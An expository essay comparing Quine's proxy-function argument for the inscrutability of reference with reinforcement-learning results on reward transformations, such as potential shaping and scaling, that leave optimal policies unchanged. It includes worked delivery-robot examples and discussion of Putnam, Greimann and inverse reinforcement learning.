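# Quine's proxy functions and reward transformations that preserve optimal policies

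## What reference, reward and invariance mean

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) argued that nothing in how people use their sentences settles which objects their words stand for. This thesis in the philosophy of language is called the inscrutability of reference. Quine's argument uses a proxy function, which is a one-to-one mapping between objects. Using this mapping to reinterpret every word of a language at once doesn't change which sentences are true.

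Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards, has a result with a similar structure. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) presents a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999: a designer can alter the rewards in a certain systematic way, known as potential shaping, without changing which behaviour is best. An observer who sees only the best behaviour therefore cannot work back to a single reward. Comparing the two results requires some terms from logic and the theory of sequential decisions.

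### Names, predicates and truth

The sentence "Rome is a city in Italy" contains a name, "Rome", and a predicate, "is a city in Italy", which is what remains when we remove the name. A name refers to one object, while a predicate is true of some objects and false of others.

Logicians make this exact with an interpretation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* defines it, an interpretation has a domain, which is the collection of objects the language is about. It assigns one member of the domain to each name, and it assigns to each predicate of this simple kind the set of members the predicate is true of.

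Suppose the domain contains only Rome, Milan and Paris. The ordinary interpretation assigns the city of Rome to the name "Rome" and the set {Rome, Milan} to the predicate "is a city in Italy". "Rome is a city in Italy" is true because the name's object belongs to the predicate's set. "Paris is a city in Italy" is false because Paris is not in that set. A predicate that relates two things gets a set of ordered pairs, so "is south of" gets (Rome, Milan), (Rome, Paris) and (Milan, Paris). In longer sentences, "not" reverses a truth value, "and" requires both parts to be true, and "every" requires a condition to hold for each member of the domain. The domain and the assignments together determine the truth value of every sentence of the language.

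It is harder to work out what a word refers to from the truth of the sentences it appears in. If "Rome" referred to Milan, "Rome is a city in Italy" would still be true, since Milan is in the set too. But "Rome is south of Milan" would become false, because Milan is not south of itself. Changing what one word refers to usually changes whether some sentence is true, which is why Quine changes all the words together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example from Quine's student Donald Davidson, in which "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true.

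### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of decisions made in steps. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, which leads to a next state and earns a reward. For example, a delivery robot starts at a depot and has to end up at a loading dock, either directly or by way of a workshop.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | direct | Dock | 4 |
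| Depot | detour | Workshop | 1 |
| Workshop | leave | Dock | 5 |
| Workshop | wait | Workshop | 0 |

When the robot reaches the dock, the task ends and the robot earns no further reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by six parts: the states, the actions, the dynamics, the probability of starting in each state, the reward function and the discount factor. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Each action in the table has only one possible outcome, which keeps the example simple but isn't required.

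A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one adds up their rewards, and the discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the rewards along the way are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the detour followed by leaving the workshop at once returns 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is more than the 4 from going direct. With γ = 0.5, the same detour returns 3.5, so going direct is better. The optimal policy therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the reward function. In what follows, γ is 0.9.

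The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Q(s, a) is the average, over the possible next states s', of R(s, a, s') + γV(s'), where R is the reward for the step and V(s') is the return the agent can expect from s' onward. If the robot behaves as well as it can after its first move, the direct route has a Q-value of 4 and the detour 5.5. At the workshop, leaving has a Q-value of 5, and waiting one step before leaving has 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The average weights each next state by its probability, so if the detour reached the workshop only four times in five and otherwise led straight to the dock, with a reward of 1 either way, its Q-value would fall to 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5) = 4.6.

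An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted return. Here it takes the detour and then leaves. Several policies can be optimal when actions tie, but the optimal Q-values are unique.

The policy ordering ranks all the policies. Among those that don't randomise, the ordering from the depot, best first, is taking the detour and then leaving (5.5), going direct (4), and taking the detour and waiting at the workshop for ever (1). Someone who knows only the optimal policy doesn't know how the others rank against each other.

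In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher has a log of what an expert did in each state, but no record of rewards, and tries to recover the reward the expert was pursuing. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the example of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants to infer the utility function behind their choices.

### What a transformation leaves unchanged

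A one-to-one mapping sends each item to exactly one item and never sends two different items to the same one. A reward transformation is a rule that turns any reward function into another, such as "double every reward". Anything a transformation leaves unchanged is invariant under it.

Suppose a town map has four squares labelled A1, A2, B1 and B2, and an index that lists the station at A1 and the museum at B2. A printer reshuffles the labels, one to each square, and corrects the index to match. The index may look different, but each entry still leads the reader to the same building, so the place an entry leads to is invariant. If the printer forgets to correct the index, visitors may look for the station in the wrong part of town. If the printer puts A1 on both the station's square and another square, the mapping is no longer one-to-one, and the station's entry no longer identifies a single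 square.

There are 24 ways to put four labels on four squares. All 24 work equally well for looking places up, as long as the index matches. They form an equivalence class, a collection whose members all agree on some stated result. Fewer labellings are acceptable if readers use the labels for more than lookup. For example, people also use a grid to see at a glance that two places lie in the same column. This works only if letters stand for columns and numbers for rows, which is true of only 4 of the 24 labellings.

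Reward functions sort into classes in the same way. Skalse and colleagues pick an object that can be computed from a reward, such as the set of optimal policies, and put two rewards in the same class exactly when they yield the same object. If the robot's reward for the direct route changes from 4 to 0, the best policy is still to take the detour and leave, so the old and new rewards are in the same class when the object is the optimal policy. They are in different classes when the object is the policy ordering, because going direct (now 0) has dropped below waiting at the workshop forever (still 1). Multiplying every reward by ten changes neither the optimal policy nor the ordering.

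Richer behaviour narrows the class but still leaves more than one member. Many models assume an agent that is more likely to take better actions but doesn't always take the best one, so its choices give some information about how much better one action is than another. But *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that only differences between the values of actions in the same state affect the choice. Adding 10 to both of the robot's rewards at the depot, for example, doesn't change the odds of a detour.

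Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the reward is for. According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity in a data source does no harm to an application if all the rewards that fit the data give the same output in that application. An engineer who only wants the robot to take the best route can use either 4 or 0 for the direct route, but the two values are not interchangeable if the engineer expects the robot to learn imperfectly and cares which of two mediocre policies it settles on.

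### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

When two accounts of something fit all the evidence, there may or may not be a fact that makes one of them right. Most of the argument about Quine and rewards depends on which is the case.

A. W. Moore, in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, states the distinction with some care. The two accounts have to be incompatible, meaning that some sentence with a fixed interpretation is true on one and false on the other. They have to be compatible with the same possible evidence. And one of them has to be true. If a fact settles which one, the choice is merely underdetermined; if no fact does, it is indeterminate. (People also use "underdetermined" for the milder case in which the evidence gathered so far leaves a question open and more evidence would close it.)

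Quine firmly held that there is no fact about what the predicates of a language denote, but he didn't think this about every question that observation can't settle. For example, two theories of the universe might assign it different geometries and compensate by saying different things about how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. Quine thought there was a fact about which theory is right, even though no observation could decide between them.

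Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that this treats like cases differently, since evidence also leaves physics open, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about tables and trees. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, Quine answers that translation stays open even after physics is settled. Two translators who accept the same complete theory of nature can still write conflicting dictionaries that each fit every physical fact in the theory. Quine held that all facts are ultimately physical, so no further fact could make one dictionary correct.

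The answer depends on Quine's narrow view of which physical facts bear on meaning. He counted only facts about how speakers are disposed to behave, above all which sentences they accept or reject in which circumstances. Moore notes that a critic can also count facts about the brain or about the causal relations between uses of a word and the things it denotes.

Quine also defended a stronger thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, on which rival translations of whole sentences can fit all the evidence and still disagree about what the sentences say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* distinguishes this thesis from the claim about reference. Quine thought the claim about reference had a "trivial proof" but came to call the claim about whole sentences a conjecture, so only the claim about reference has a theorem to compare with the one about rewards.

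It is less clear how the distinction applies to rewards. Skalse and colleagues write of a true reward function and ask how much of it the data reveal, so they treat the problem as one of underdetermination from the start. That seems right for a programmed robot, because an engineer typed a 4 beside the direct route and anyone with access can read it in the file. A human commuter has no such file. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of attempts to infer travellers' preferences from their journeys, warns that two methods can produce the same policy while giving the reward different meanings, and that a learned reward can absorb beliefs or constraints that the model left out. The question of what the commuter's reward really is, apart from all the models that fit, may have no answer.

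Two schemes of reference may also differ without conflicting. "The table is 50 inches long" and "the table is 127 centimetres long" use different numbers but are compatible, so they fail Moore's requirement of incompatibility, and there is no question of which is true. Davidson thought reference was like this. On Davidson's view, an interpreter picks a scheme and sticks to it, as one picks Fahrenheit or centigrade, and a second scheme casts no more doubt on meaning than a second scale casts on temperature. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995), among other works, examines how close the analogy with measurement is.

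The same behaviour can be consistent with many different rewards. This could be what Quine found about words, or it could be like having several units for one length. The robot's rewards could support either reading. Multiplying them all by ten looks like only a change of unit. Replacing the 4 with a 0 looks like a different account of what the robot is for, yet a robot that acts on the new rewards takes the same detour.

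## Quine's proxy functions: every word reinterpreted, every sentence still true

Quine first used proxy functions to decide when a theory can do without some of its objects. They appear in "Ontological Reduction and the World of Numbers", a 1964 essay in his *The Ways of Paradox and Other Essays*. He later used them to argue that reference is inscrutable.

### From replacing numbers to replacing everything

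Mathematicians can define numbers as classes in several ways. The logician Gottlob Frege defined 5 as the class of all classes with five members, while John von Neumann defined it as the class of all numbers less than 5. These are different classes, but arithmetic works equally well with either. Quine took this to suggest that anything with the right structure can replace the numbers.

That standard is too easy to meet. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic, implies that any true theory can be reinterpreted so that it is about the natural numbers and still true. If that were enough, anyone could replace planets and people with numbers. Quine therefore also required anyone replacing old objects with new ones to specify which new object stands in for each old one. A proxy function does this, but the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem doesn't generally provide one.

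One of Quine's main examples was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's treatment of temperature. Carnap read "The temperature of the bath is 40°C" as relating the bath to the ordinary number 40, rather than to a special object, 40°C. He did this with the predicate "temperature in degrees centigrade". The proxy function sends each n°C to n.

In *Is Everything a Set?*, Kemp (2017) traces the idea through Quine's later work. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine held that any difference in meaning must show up in behaviour, particularly in which sentences people accept or reject. In 1976 he replaced everything with sets. He identified each point of space-time with four numbers, three for place and one for time, and each physical object with a set of such points. He seems to have backed away from this almost at once. In *Theories and Things* (1981) he put more weight on one-to-one replacements,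 and concluded from them that reference is inscrutable and that a theory's structure matters rather than its choice of objects.

An example from the 1981 book replaces each dog with the region of space and time that the dog fills over its life. "Fido" then names a region, and "is a dog" is true of the regions that dogs fill. Anyone who points at the dog also points at the region.

Most later discussions use the definition of a proxy function from Quine's *Pursuit of Truth* (1990, revised 1992). *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (Reynolds, 1994) quotes it as an "explicit one-to-one transformation" of the objects in our universe. "Explicit" means that whenever we can specify an object, we can also specify its proxy.

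### The theorem and its proof

Take any interpretation with domain D, and let f be a one-to-one function on D. We can use f to build a second interpretation:

- Its domain contains the object f(d) for each d in D, and nothing else.
- If a name referred to d, it now refers to f(d).
- A predicate now holds of the proxies of the things it used to hold of, and of nothing else. If a two-place predicate held of the pair (d, e), it now holds of (f(d), f(e)), and likewise for predicates with more places.

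The theorem is that every sentence has the same truth value on both interpretations.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the simplest sentences keep their truth values, and then that each way of building longer sentences preserves this. It must also cover expressions like "x is foggy", from which "Everything is foggy" is built, and which is neither true nor false until we say what x stands for. So we prove that an expression is true on the old interpretation with x standing for d exactly when it is true on the new one with x standing for f(d).

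The simplest case is a one-place predicate applied to a name or variable. If the name or variable stood for d, it now stands for f(d). If the predicate held of d, it now holds of f(d), because we built the new interpretation that way. Conversely, if the predicate now holds of f(d), then f(d) must be the proxy of something the predicate used to hold of. That thing must be d, because no two objects share a proxy. The same argument works for predicates with more places.

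f must also be one-to-one for identity sentences to keep their truth values. If the names "a" and "b" referred to one object, they now refer to one proxy, and "a is the same thing as b" is still true. If they referred to two objects, they now refer to two proxies, and the sentence is still false.

The truth values of "not A" and "A and B" depend only on those of A and B, so they don't change if A and B keep their truth values. Other connectives, such as "or", can be defined from "not" and "and".

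The last case is the quantifiers. "Everything is such that …" is true on the original interpretation exactly when the rest of the sentence is true with x standing for each d in D. By the earlier steps, the rest is true with x standing for d on the original interpretation exactly when it is true with x standing for f(d) on the new one. The objects f(d) make up the whole new domain, so the full sentence is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the original. "Something is F" is equivalent to "not everything is not F", so it needs no separate step.

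The construction doesn't change the meanings of "not", "and", "every" or "is the same thing as". Sher makes this point in *The model-theoretic argument* about permutations, which are one-to-one functions that map a domain onto itself. If we shuffle the objects, the identity relation still relates each thing to itself, and a set that had three members still has three. So "every word" in Quine's argument means every name and every ordinary predicate.

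The new domain can differ from the old one. If the old domain is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and f adds one to each number, then "zero" refers to 1, and "every number" ranges over the numbers from 1 up.

### London, Everest and the Moon

Reynolds works through an example from the philosopher Robert Kirk. The function f sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon, and the Moon to London, and it maps everything else to itself. To keep the example small, we can suppose that these three are the only objects in the domain and that only London is foggy today.

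| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is foggy" | London | Everest |
| "is on Earth" | London, Everest | Everest, the Moon |
| "is older than" | (Moon, Everest), (Moon, London), (Everest, London) | (London, Moon), (London, Everest), (Moon, Everest) |

"London is foggy" is true on the ordinary interpretation. On the new one, "London" refers to Everest, which is f of London, and "is foggy" is true of whatever is f of a foggy thing. Since London is foggy, "is foggy" is true of Everest, and the sentence is still true.

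Either change alone would make "London is foggy" false. If only the name changed, "London" would refer to Everest, which is not foggy. If only the predicate changed, it would apply only to things that are f of a foggy thing, and London is f of the Moon, which is not foggy. With both changes the sentence is still true, because "London" refers to Everest, and Everest is f of London, which is foggy.

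False sentences stay false, and more complicated sentences also keep their truth values. "The Moon is foggy" is false on both interpretations, because on the new one "the Moon" refers to London, and the new "is foggy" isn't true of London. "Everest is older than London" is now about the Moon and Everest, in that order, and it is still true because the new "is older than" holds of that pair. "Everything foggy is on Earth" is still true because the new "is foggy" holds only of Everest, and the new "is on Earth" holds of Everest too.

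The example uses a city, a mountain and a moon because they have little in common. The proof allows any f, however strange, as long as it is one-to-one. *The price of inscrutability* (Williams, 2007) extends the result from the small language used here to the much richer formal languages that linguists use.

### When two objects share a proxy

In 1964 Quine preferred to let different things share a proxy, so that the number 20 could stand in for both 20°C and 20 metres. The philosopher Nelson Goodman insisted that proxy functions be one-to-one. The proof shows the drawback of Quine's choice.

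Suppose a pipe is 20 metres long and has a temperature of 20°C. "Something is both the length of the pipe and its temperature" is false if 20 metres and 20°C are different objects. Replacing both with the number 20 makes the sentence true. The replacement preserves truth values only if the theory doesn't allow sentences that identify lengths with temperatures.

Sharing a proxy does less harm when a theory's predicates don't distinguish the objects that share it. In a language whose only predicates are about how much people earn, one number could stand in for everyone on the same salary, since each predicate holds either of all of them or of none. The steps of the proof for predicates, connectives and quantifiers still work, but the step for identity fails. "At least two people earn exactly £30,000" becomes false, because everyone on that salary now has the same proxy.

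Quine thought that merging indistinguishable objects was a respectable way to make a theory more economical. Merging is less useful for showing that nothing changes when we reinterpret a language, because merged objects can no longer be counted separately or told apart. A one-to-one function keeps the objects distinct, and its inverse recovers the originals.

### Putnam's cats and cherries

So far the theorem has been about which sentences are actually true. But someone who understands "A cat is on a mat" also knows in what other circumstances it would have been true or false. A critic could hope that these other circumstances, which philosophers call possible worlds, would rule out the strange interpretations.

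In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine what their words refer to. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, summarise his example, "A cat is on a mat". "Is on" keeps its ordinary meaning, but what "cat" and "mat" apply to in a possible world depends on which of three cases holds there.

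| Case | "cat" applies to | "mat" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

In each case the truth value is the one the sentence has on its ordinary interpretation. In the first case the sentence is true because a cherry is on a tree. The second case needs no trick. In the third the sentence has to be false, and it is, since no cherry sits on a quark. (Abbott and Hauser list quarks under "cat" in this case. What matters is that nothing in the first set is on anything in the second.)

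The actual world belongs to the first case, because it contains both cats on mats and cherries on trees. So on this interpretation "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world, but the sentence still has the right truth value in every possible world.

The example preserves the truth value of only this one sentence. "A cat is asleep" would now be false, since cherries don't sleep. To preserve the truth value of every sentence, one has to reinterpret the other predicates too, including "is asleep" and "is on", and Abbott and Hauser report that Putnam proved formally that this can be done. For sentences without words like "possibly" and "necessarily", it is enough to choose a one-to-one function for each possible world and repeat the proof above in each world. Unlike the example, the general method wouldn't make "cat" apply to every cherry. There are far more cherries than cats, so a one-to-one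 function would make "cat" apply to only some cherries, one for each cat.

Putnam used the possibility that "cat" refers to cherries to argue against metaphysical realism, the view that the world consists of a fixed stock of objects independent of our minds and has exactly one true and complete description. He objected that this view has no intelligible way of ruling out such strange interpretations. He meant the argument as a reductio, which refutes a view by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it, whereas Quine accepted the conclusion. Holliday, in *New Philosophy for a New Millennium*, quotes a later passage in which Putnam confirms that he intended a reductio.

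### What Quine concludes

The theorem shows that many interpretations agree on the truth value of every sentence. To conclude that reference is inscrutable, Quine also needs the premise that an interpretation only has to get those truth values right.

He believes this because people learn and use language in public. As Reynolds describes Quine's position, a translator has two kinds of evidence: which situations prompt speakers to accept or reject a sentence, and how their attitudes to different sentences are related. For example, if speakers accept a combination of two sentences exactly when they accept each of them separately, the word that joins them probably means "and". All of this evidence is about sentences and bears on a word only through the sentences it appears in, so if two interpretations agree on the sentences, no evidence favours either.

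Quine's step from "no evidence" to "no fact" relies on his narrow view of which facts bear on meaning. According to Kemp, Quine didn't seriously consider that other facts, such as causal links between words and things, might narrow reference down further.

Quine agrees that "London" refers to London, but the sentence "'London' refers to London" is true on both interpretations. "Refers to" is a two-place predicate, and it is reinterpreted like any other. It used to hold of the word "London" and the city, and it now holds of the word "London" and Everest. The last word of the sentence now stands for Everest too, so the sentence is still true, and a speaker of the reinterpreted language would insist on it as firmly as we do.

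Quine concludes that saying what a word refers to makes sense only relative to a translation manual, which systematically matches the expressions of one language with those of another. The word "dog" refers to dogs under a manual that matches it with "dog" and to space-time regions under one that matches it with "space-time region of a dog", and both manuals are consistent with the facts.

We can ask what the words in the manual refer to, then ask the same about the manual for those words, and so on. Quine stops this regress by taking our own language at face value. People who speak as we do don't normally ask whether "dog" refers to dogs.

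Proxy functions did not make Quine doubt that dogs exist. Kemp points out that a proxy function may change what words refer to without changing which objects exist. London, Everest and the Moon all still exist after the reinterpretation. Quine held that science is how we find out what exists, and that no philosophical standpoint outside science could overrule it.

### Why whole sentences are a different matter

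In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine describes the inscrutability of reference as a case where differences between words "so offset one another as to sustain an identical translation of the sentence".

Proxy functions can't support Quine's stronger thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, because they are designed to leave the sentences the same. A translation manual built with one will never differ from the original manual on any sentence. Quine had no similar theorem for rival translations of whole sentences, only a conjecture.

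Quine's opponents also have to give up less to accept the claim about reference. They can still believe that every sentence has one definite meaning, while accepting that different interpretations of its words would produce that meaning. They only have to drop the idea that a sentence's meaning fixes what each of its words refers to. But Reynolds argues that the reinterpreted sentences aren't quite equivalent to the originals, since the reinterpreted "London is foggy" depends on Everest's existence in a way that the original doesn't.

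Quine's best-known example, from *Word and Object* (1960), supports the same conclusion about reference in a different way. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language use the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. The word might apply to rabbits, to parts of rabbits or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, since none of these is ever present without the others. But a single rabbit has many parts, so a linguist who prefers "rabbit part" must also adjust the translations of "one", "two" and "the same". Proxy functions need no such adjustment, because they are one-to-one. They also allow a much wider range of referents, whereas the candidates in the rabbit example are all in the same place.

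### Greimann's objection

The philosopher Dirk Greimann thinks Quine has misread his own result. On Greimann's view, if Quine is right about what fixes reference, proxy functions show that a word is ambiguous. He denies that they give us several correct interpretations of the word.

The objection goes back to a problem of Frege's. Suppose we explain directions by the rule that two lines have the same direction exactly when they are parallel. The rule doesn't settle whether the direction of the Earth's axis is Julius Caesar. It allows this odd answer as long as every line parallel to the axis also has Caesar as its direction and no other line does. In 1893 Frege used a permutation argument much like Quine's to show that one of his own axioms left the reference of certain terms open in this way.

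Quine regarded Frege's problem as a special case of his own discovery, but Frege saw it as a defect he had to repair. He thought that a description that fits several things refers to nothing. Kant wrote more than one book, so "the book written by Kant" refers to none of them.

Greimann applies this to "Fido". If only verbal behaviour fixes what the name refers to, then Fido and all of his proxies qualify equally well, so "Fido" fails to single out one thing, just as "the book written by Kant" does. By Frege's standard, "Fido is a dog" is then neither true nor false. Quine preferred Bertrand Russell's analysis, on which a sentence containing a description is true only if exactly one thing fits the description. By that standard, "Fido is a dog" is false, and so is almost everything else we believe. Greimann concludes that reference must depend on more than verbal behaviour.

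Quine doesn't think a translation manual helps fix what words refer to. The only facts he allows are about how speakers are disposed to use their sentences, and the choice of a manual isn't one of them. The manual's words are also just as ambiguous as the words they translate.

The best reply on Quine's behalf is that "Exactly one thing is Fido" stays true under reinterpretation. Quine's preferred notation turns names into predicates, so "Fido" becomes "is Fido". This predicate holds of one dog on the ordinary interpretation and of one region of space-time on the new one. The proof guarantees that the sentence is true on both, since "exactly one" is built from identity and the quantifiers. There would be more than one Fido only if the predicate held of both the dog and the region on a single interpretation, and it doesn't. "Fido is a dog" is also true on every interpretation that proxy functions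 produce.

Quine can add that a sentence can be true without anyone first picking out a single referent for each word. Kemp attributes to him a standard that goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, under which an account of reference is adequate if it gives sentences the right truth conditions. Two accounts that do so are interchangeable by this standard.

This is enough to answer the charge that nearly all our beliefs would be false, but it does not explain what makes "Fido is a dog" true if nothing ties "Fido" to one object rather than another. Quine has to answer that the circumstances of use attach to the sentence as a whole, and that we assign objects to its words afterwards.

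Greimann considers a version of this answer in which "Fido" works like a variable. The theory then amounts only to the claim that some objects are related in certain ways, without naming any of them. He grants that its sentences could be true and that it wouldn't matter which objects we chose. But he points out that the theory would no longer contain a name whose reference could be indeterminate. Quine would therefore have to give up the argument's intended conclusion, that "Fido" has several equally correct referents.

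## Which changes to a reward function leave the best behaviour unchanged

The theorem about rewards came out of a practical problem. A program that receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal may take a long time to learn anything. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, but these can change which behaviour is best.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Klassen quotes their account, in which they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 to each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. Each forward-and-back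 pair then earns 1, so without discounting the program can build up an arbitrarily large reward by repeating the pair and never reaching the goal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer with the same fault. It is rewarded for touching the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

The bicycle's designer can solve this by also subtracting 3 from the reward for each move away from the goal. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did originally. Potential shaping, the subject of Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, generalises this fix. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s'. The bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move closer to the goal.

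### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

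A Q-value is an average of returns from one state, so every Q-value at a state s falls by the same amount:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The differences in value between actions in the same state don't change, so the best action is still the best. This is true whichever policy the agent follows afterwards, and the proof uses no facts about the dynamics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares the cancellation to conservative forces in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to move an object depends only on where it starts and ends.

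A simpler version of the delivery robot's task illustrates the theorem. The direct route from the depot to the dock gives a reward of 4. The detour gives 0 on reaching the workshop and 6 on leaving it for the dock, where the task ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The table gives the original rewards and two shaped versions. In the first, the workshop has a potential of 10 and the other places have 0. In the second, the potentials are 5.4 for the depot, 6 for the workshop and 0 for the dock.

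| | Original | First shaping | Second shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to dock | 4 | 4 | −1.4 |
| Depot to workshop | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Workshop to dock | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Return, direct | 4 | 4 | −1.4 |
| Return, detour | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |

In the first shaping, the robot gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the workshop and 6 − 10 = −4 for leaving it. The detour's return is still 9 + 0.9 × (−4) = 5.4. Someone reading these rewards might think that the robot's purpose was to visit the workshop and that leaving was a drawback, whereas they might conclude the opposite from the original rewards.

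The second shaping uses the best return available from each state as its potential. Both returns fall by 5.4, the depot's potential, and every correct step now has a reward of 0. The wrong turn at the depot has an immediate reward of −1.4, so the robot can choose well without looking ahead. Designers therefore try to choose potentials close to the best available returns. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crossed a grid on which each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. The potential was minus a rough estimate of the number of moves left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Parr notes that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, although it can't change which policy is optimal.

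### Tasks that end

In a task that ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not have time to shrink to zero. Suppose the designer gives the dock a potential of 20 and every other place 0. The direct route then gains 18 on its only step, while the detour gains 18 one step later, which discounting reduces to 16.2. The direct route is now worth 22 and the detour 21.6, so the best policy has changed. The usual remedy, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to give every final state a potential of zero.

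Adding a constant to every reward can cause the same trouble in a task that ends, because longer routes collect the constant more often. Subtracting 10 from each of the robot's original rewards makes the direct route worth −6 and the detour −13.6, so the robot should go direct. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* likewise warns, in the case of travellers, that a constant is harmless only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled. If a task never ends, adding a constant is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential, so the best behaviour stays the same. With γ = 0.9, for example, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to every reward.

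Discounting also complicates the lesson about loops from the bicycle example. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero. With γ = 0.9, a two-step loop that starts and ends in a state with potential −10 gains 0.81 × (−10) + 10 = 1.9 each time round. This still gives the agent no reason to circle, because circling for ever gains 10 in total, the same as going straight to a final state.

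### No other added reward is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward can't be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), adding it changes the optimal policies for some dynamics and some original rewards.

The robot's three steps are enough to show why. Suppose a designer adds a bonus, positive or negative, to each step. We can try to write the bonuses as shaping, with the dock's potential at zero. The bonus for going direct must then be −Φ(depot), and the bonus for leaving the workshop must be −Φ(workshop). These fix both potentials, so the bonus for entering the workshop must be 0.9Φ(workshop) − Φ(depot). If it is instead this amount plus some nonzero δ, the detour gains δ relative to the direct route. We can then choose original rewards that put the detour behind by less than δ if δ is positive, or ahead by less than |δ| if δ is negative, so that the bonuses reverse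 the order of the two routes.

For example, a designer might subtract 2 from the robot's reward for entering the workshop and change nothing else. The detour's value falls from 5.4 to 3.4, so the direct route becomes best. Subtracting only 1 leaves the detour ahead, 4.4 to 4, but it would change the best route if the direct route were worth 5.

The same argument works in a larger problem, because we can choose dynamics that offer the agent only these routes. It also covers bonuses that depend on the action as well as the two states. If two actions earn different bonuses for the same step, we can choose dynamics in which both lead to the same state and original rewards that make them equally good, so adding the bonuses makes one action better than the other.

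The converse therefore applies to a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics, but one who knows the robot's map and rewards can safely impose a penalty of 1. Ng, Harada and Russell allow for this by adding that other changes may be safe under "further assumptions" about the decision process.

Most designers know only part of the dynamics. They may know, for example, that a robot lives on a grid and can't jump across it, but not where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that in many such cases, potential shaping is still the only addition to the reward that is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. This holds if, whenever a state might lead to either of two next states, the agent could have one action that reaches the first and another that reaches the second. So knowing that some steps are impossible doesn't necessarily give the designer more freedom to change the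 rewards for the possible ones.

### Scaling and redistribution

The converse concerns added rewards, but multiplying every reward by a positive number, such as ten, also leaves the best policies unchanged. A negative number would reverse the ranking of policies, and zero would make them all equally good. Scaling and shaping together multiply the returns from a given state by a positive number and add a constant, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does to temperatures.

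A third kind of change alters the rewards for an action's random outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms on the toss of a fair coin. One reward function gives 2 in either room. Another gives 10 in the first room and −6 in the second. Both give 2 on average, and a Q-value depends on the reward only through its average, so the action has the same Q-value under both.

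Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution, or next-state redistribution: any change that preserves the average reward of each action in each state under the given dynamics. They proved that two reward functions have the same Q-values exactly when they differ in this way. The proof rearranges the definition of a Q-value:

average reward of a in s = Q(s, a) − γ × (average V(s') over the next states)

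The Q-values determine everything on the right, so they determine the average rewards, which in turn determine the Q-values. Neither determines the individual rewards that are averaged over the possible outcomes.

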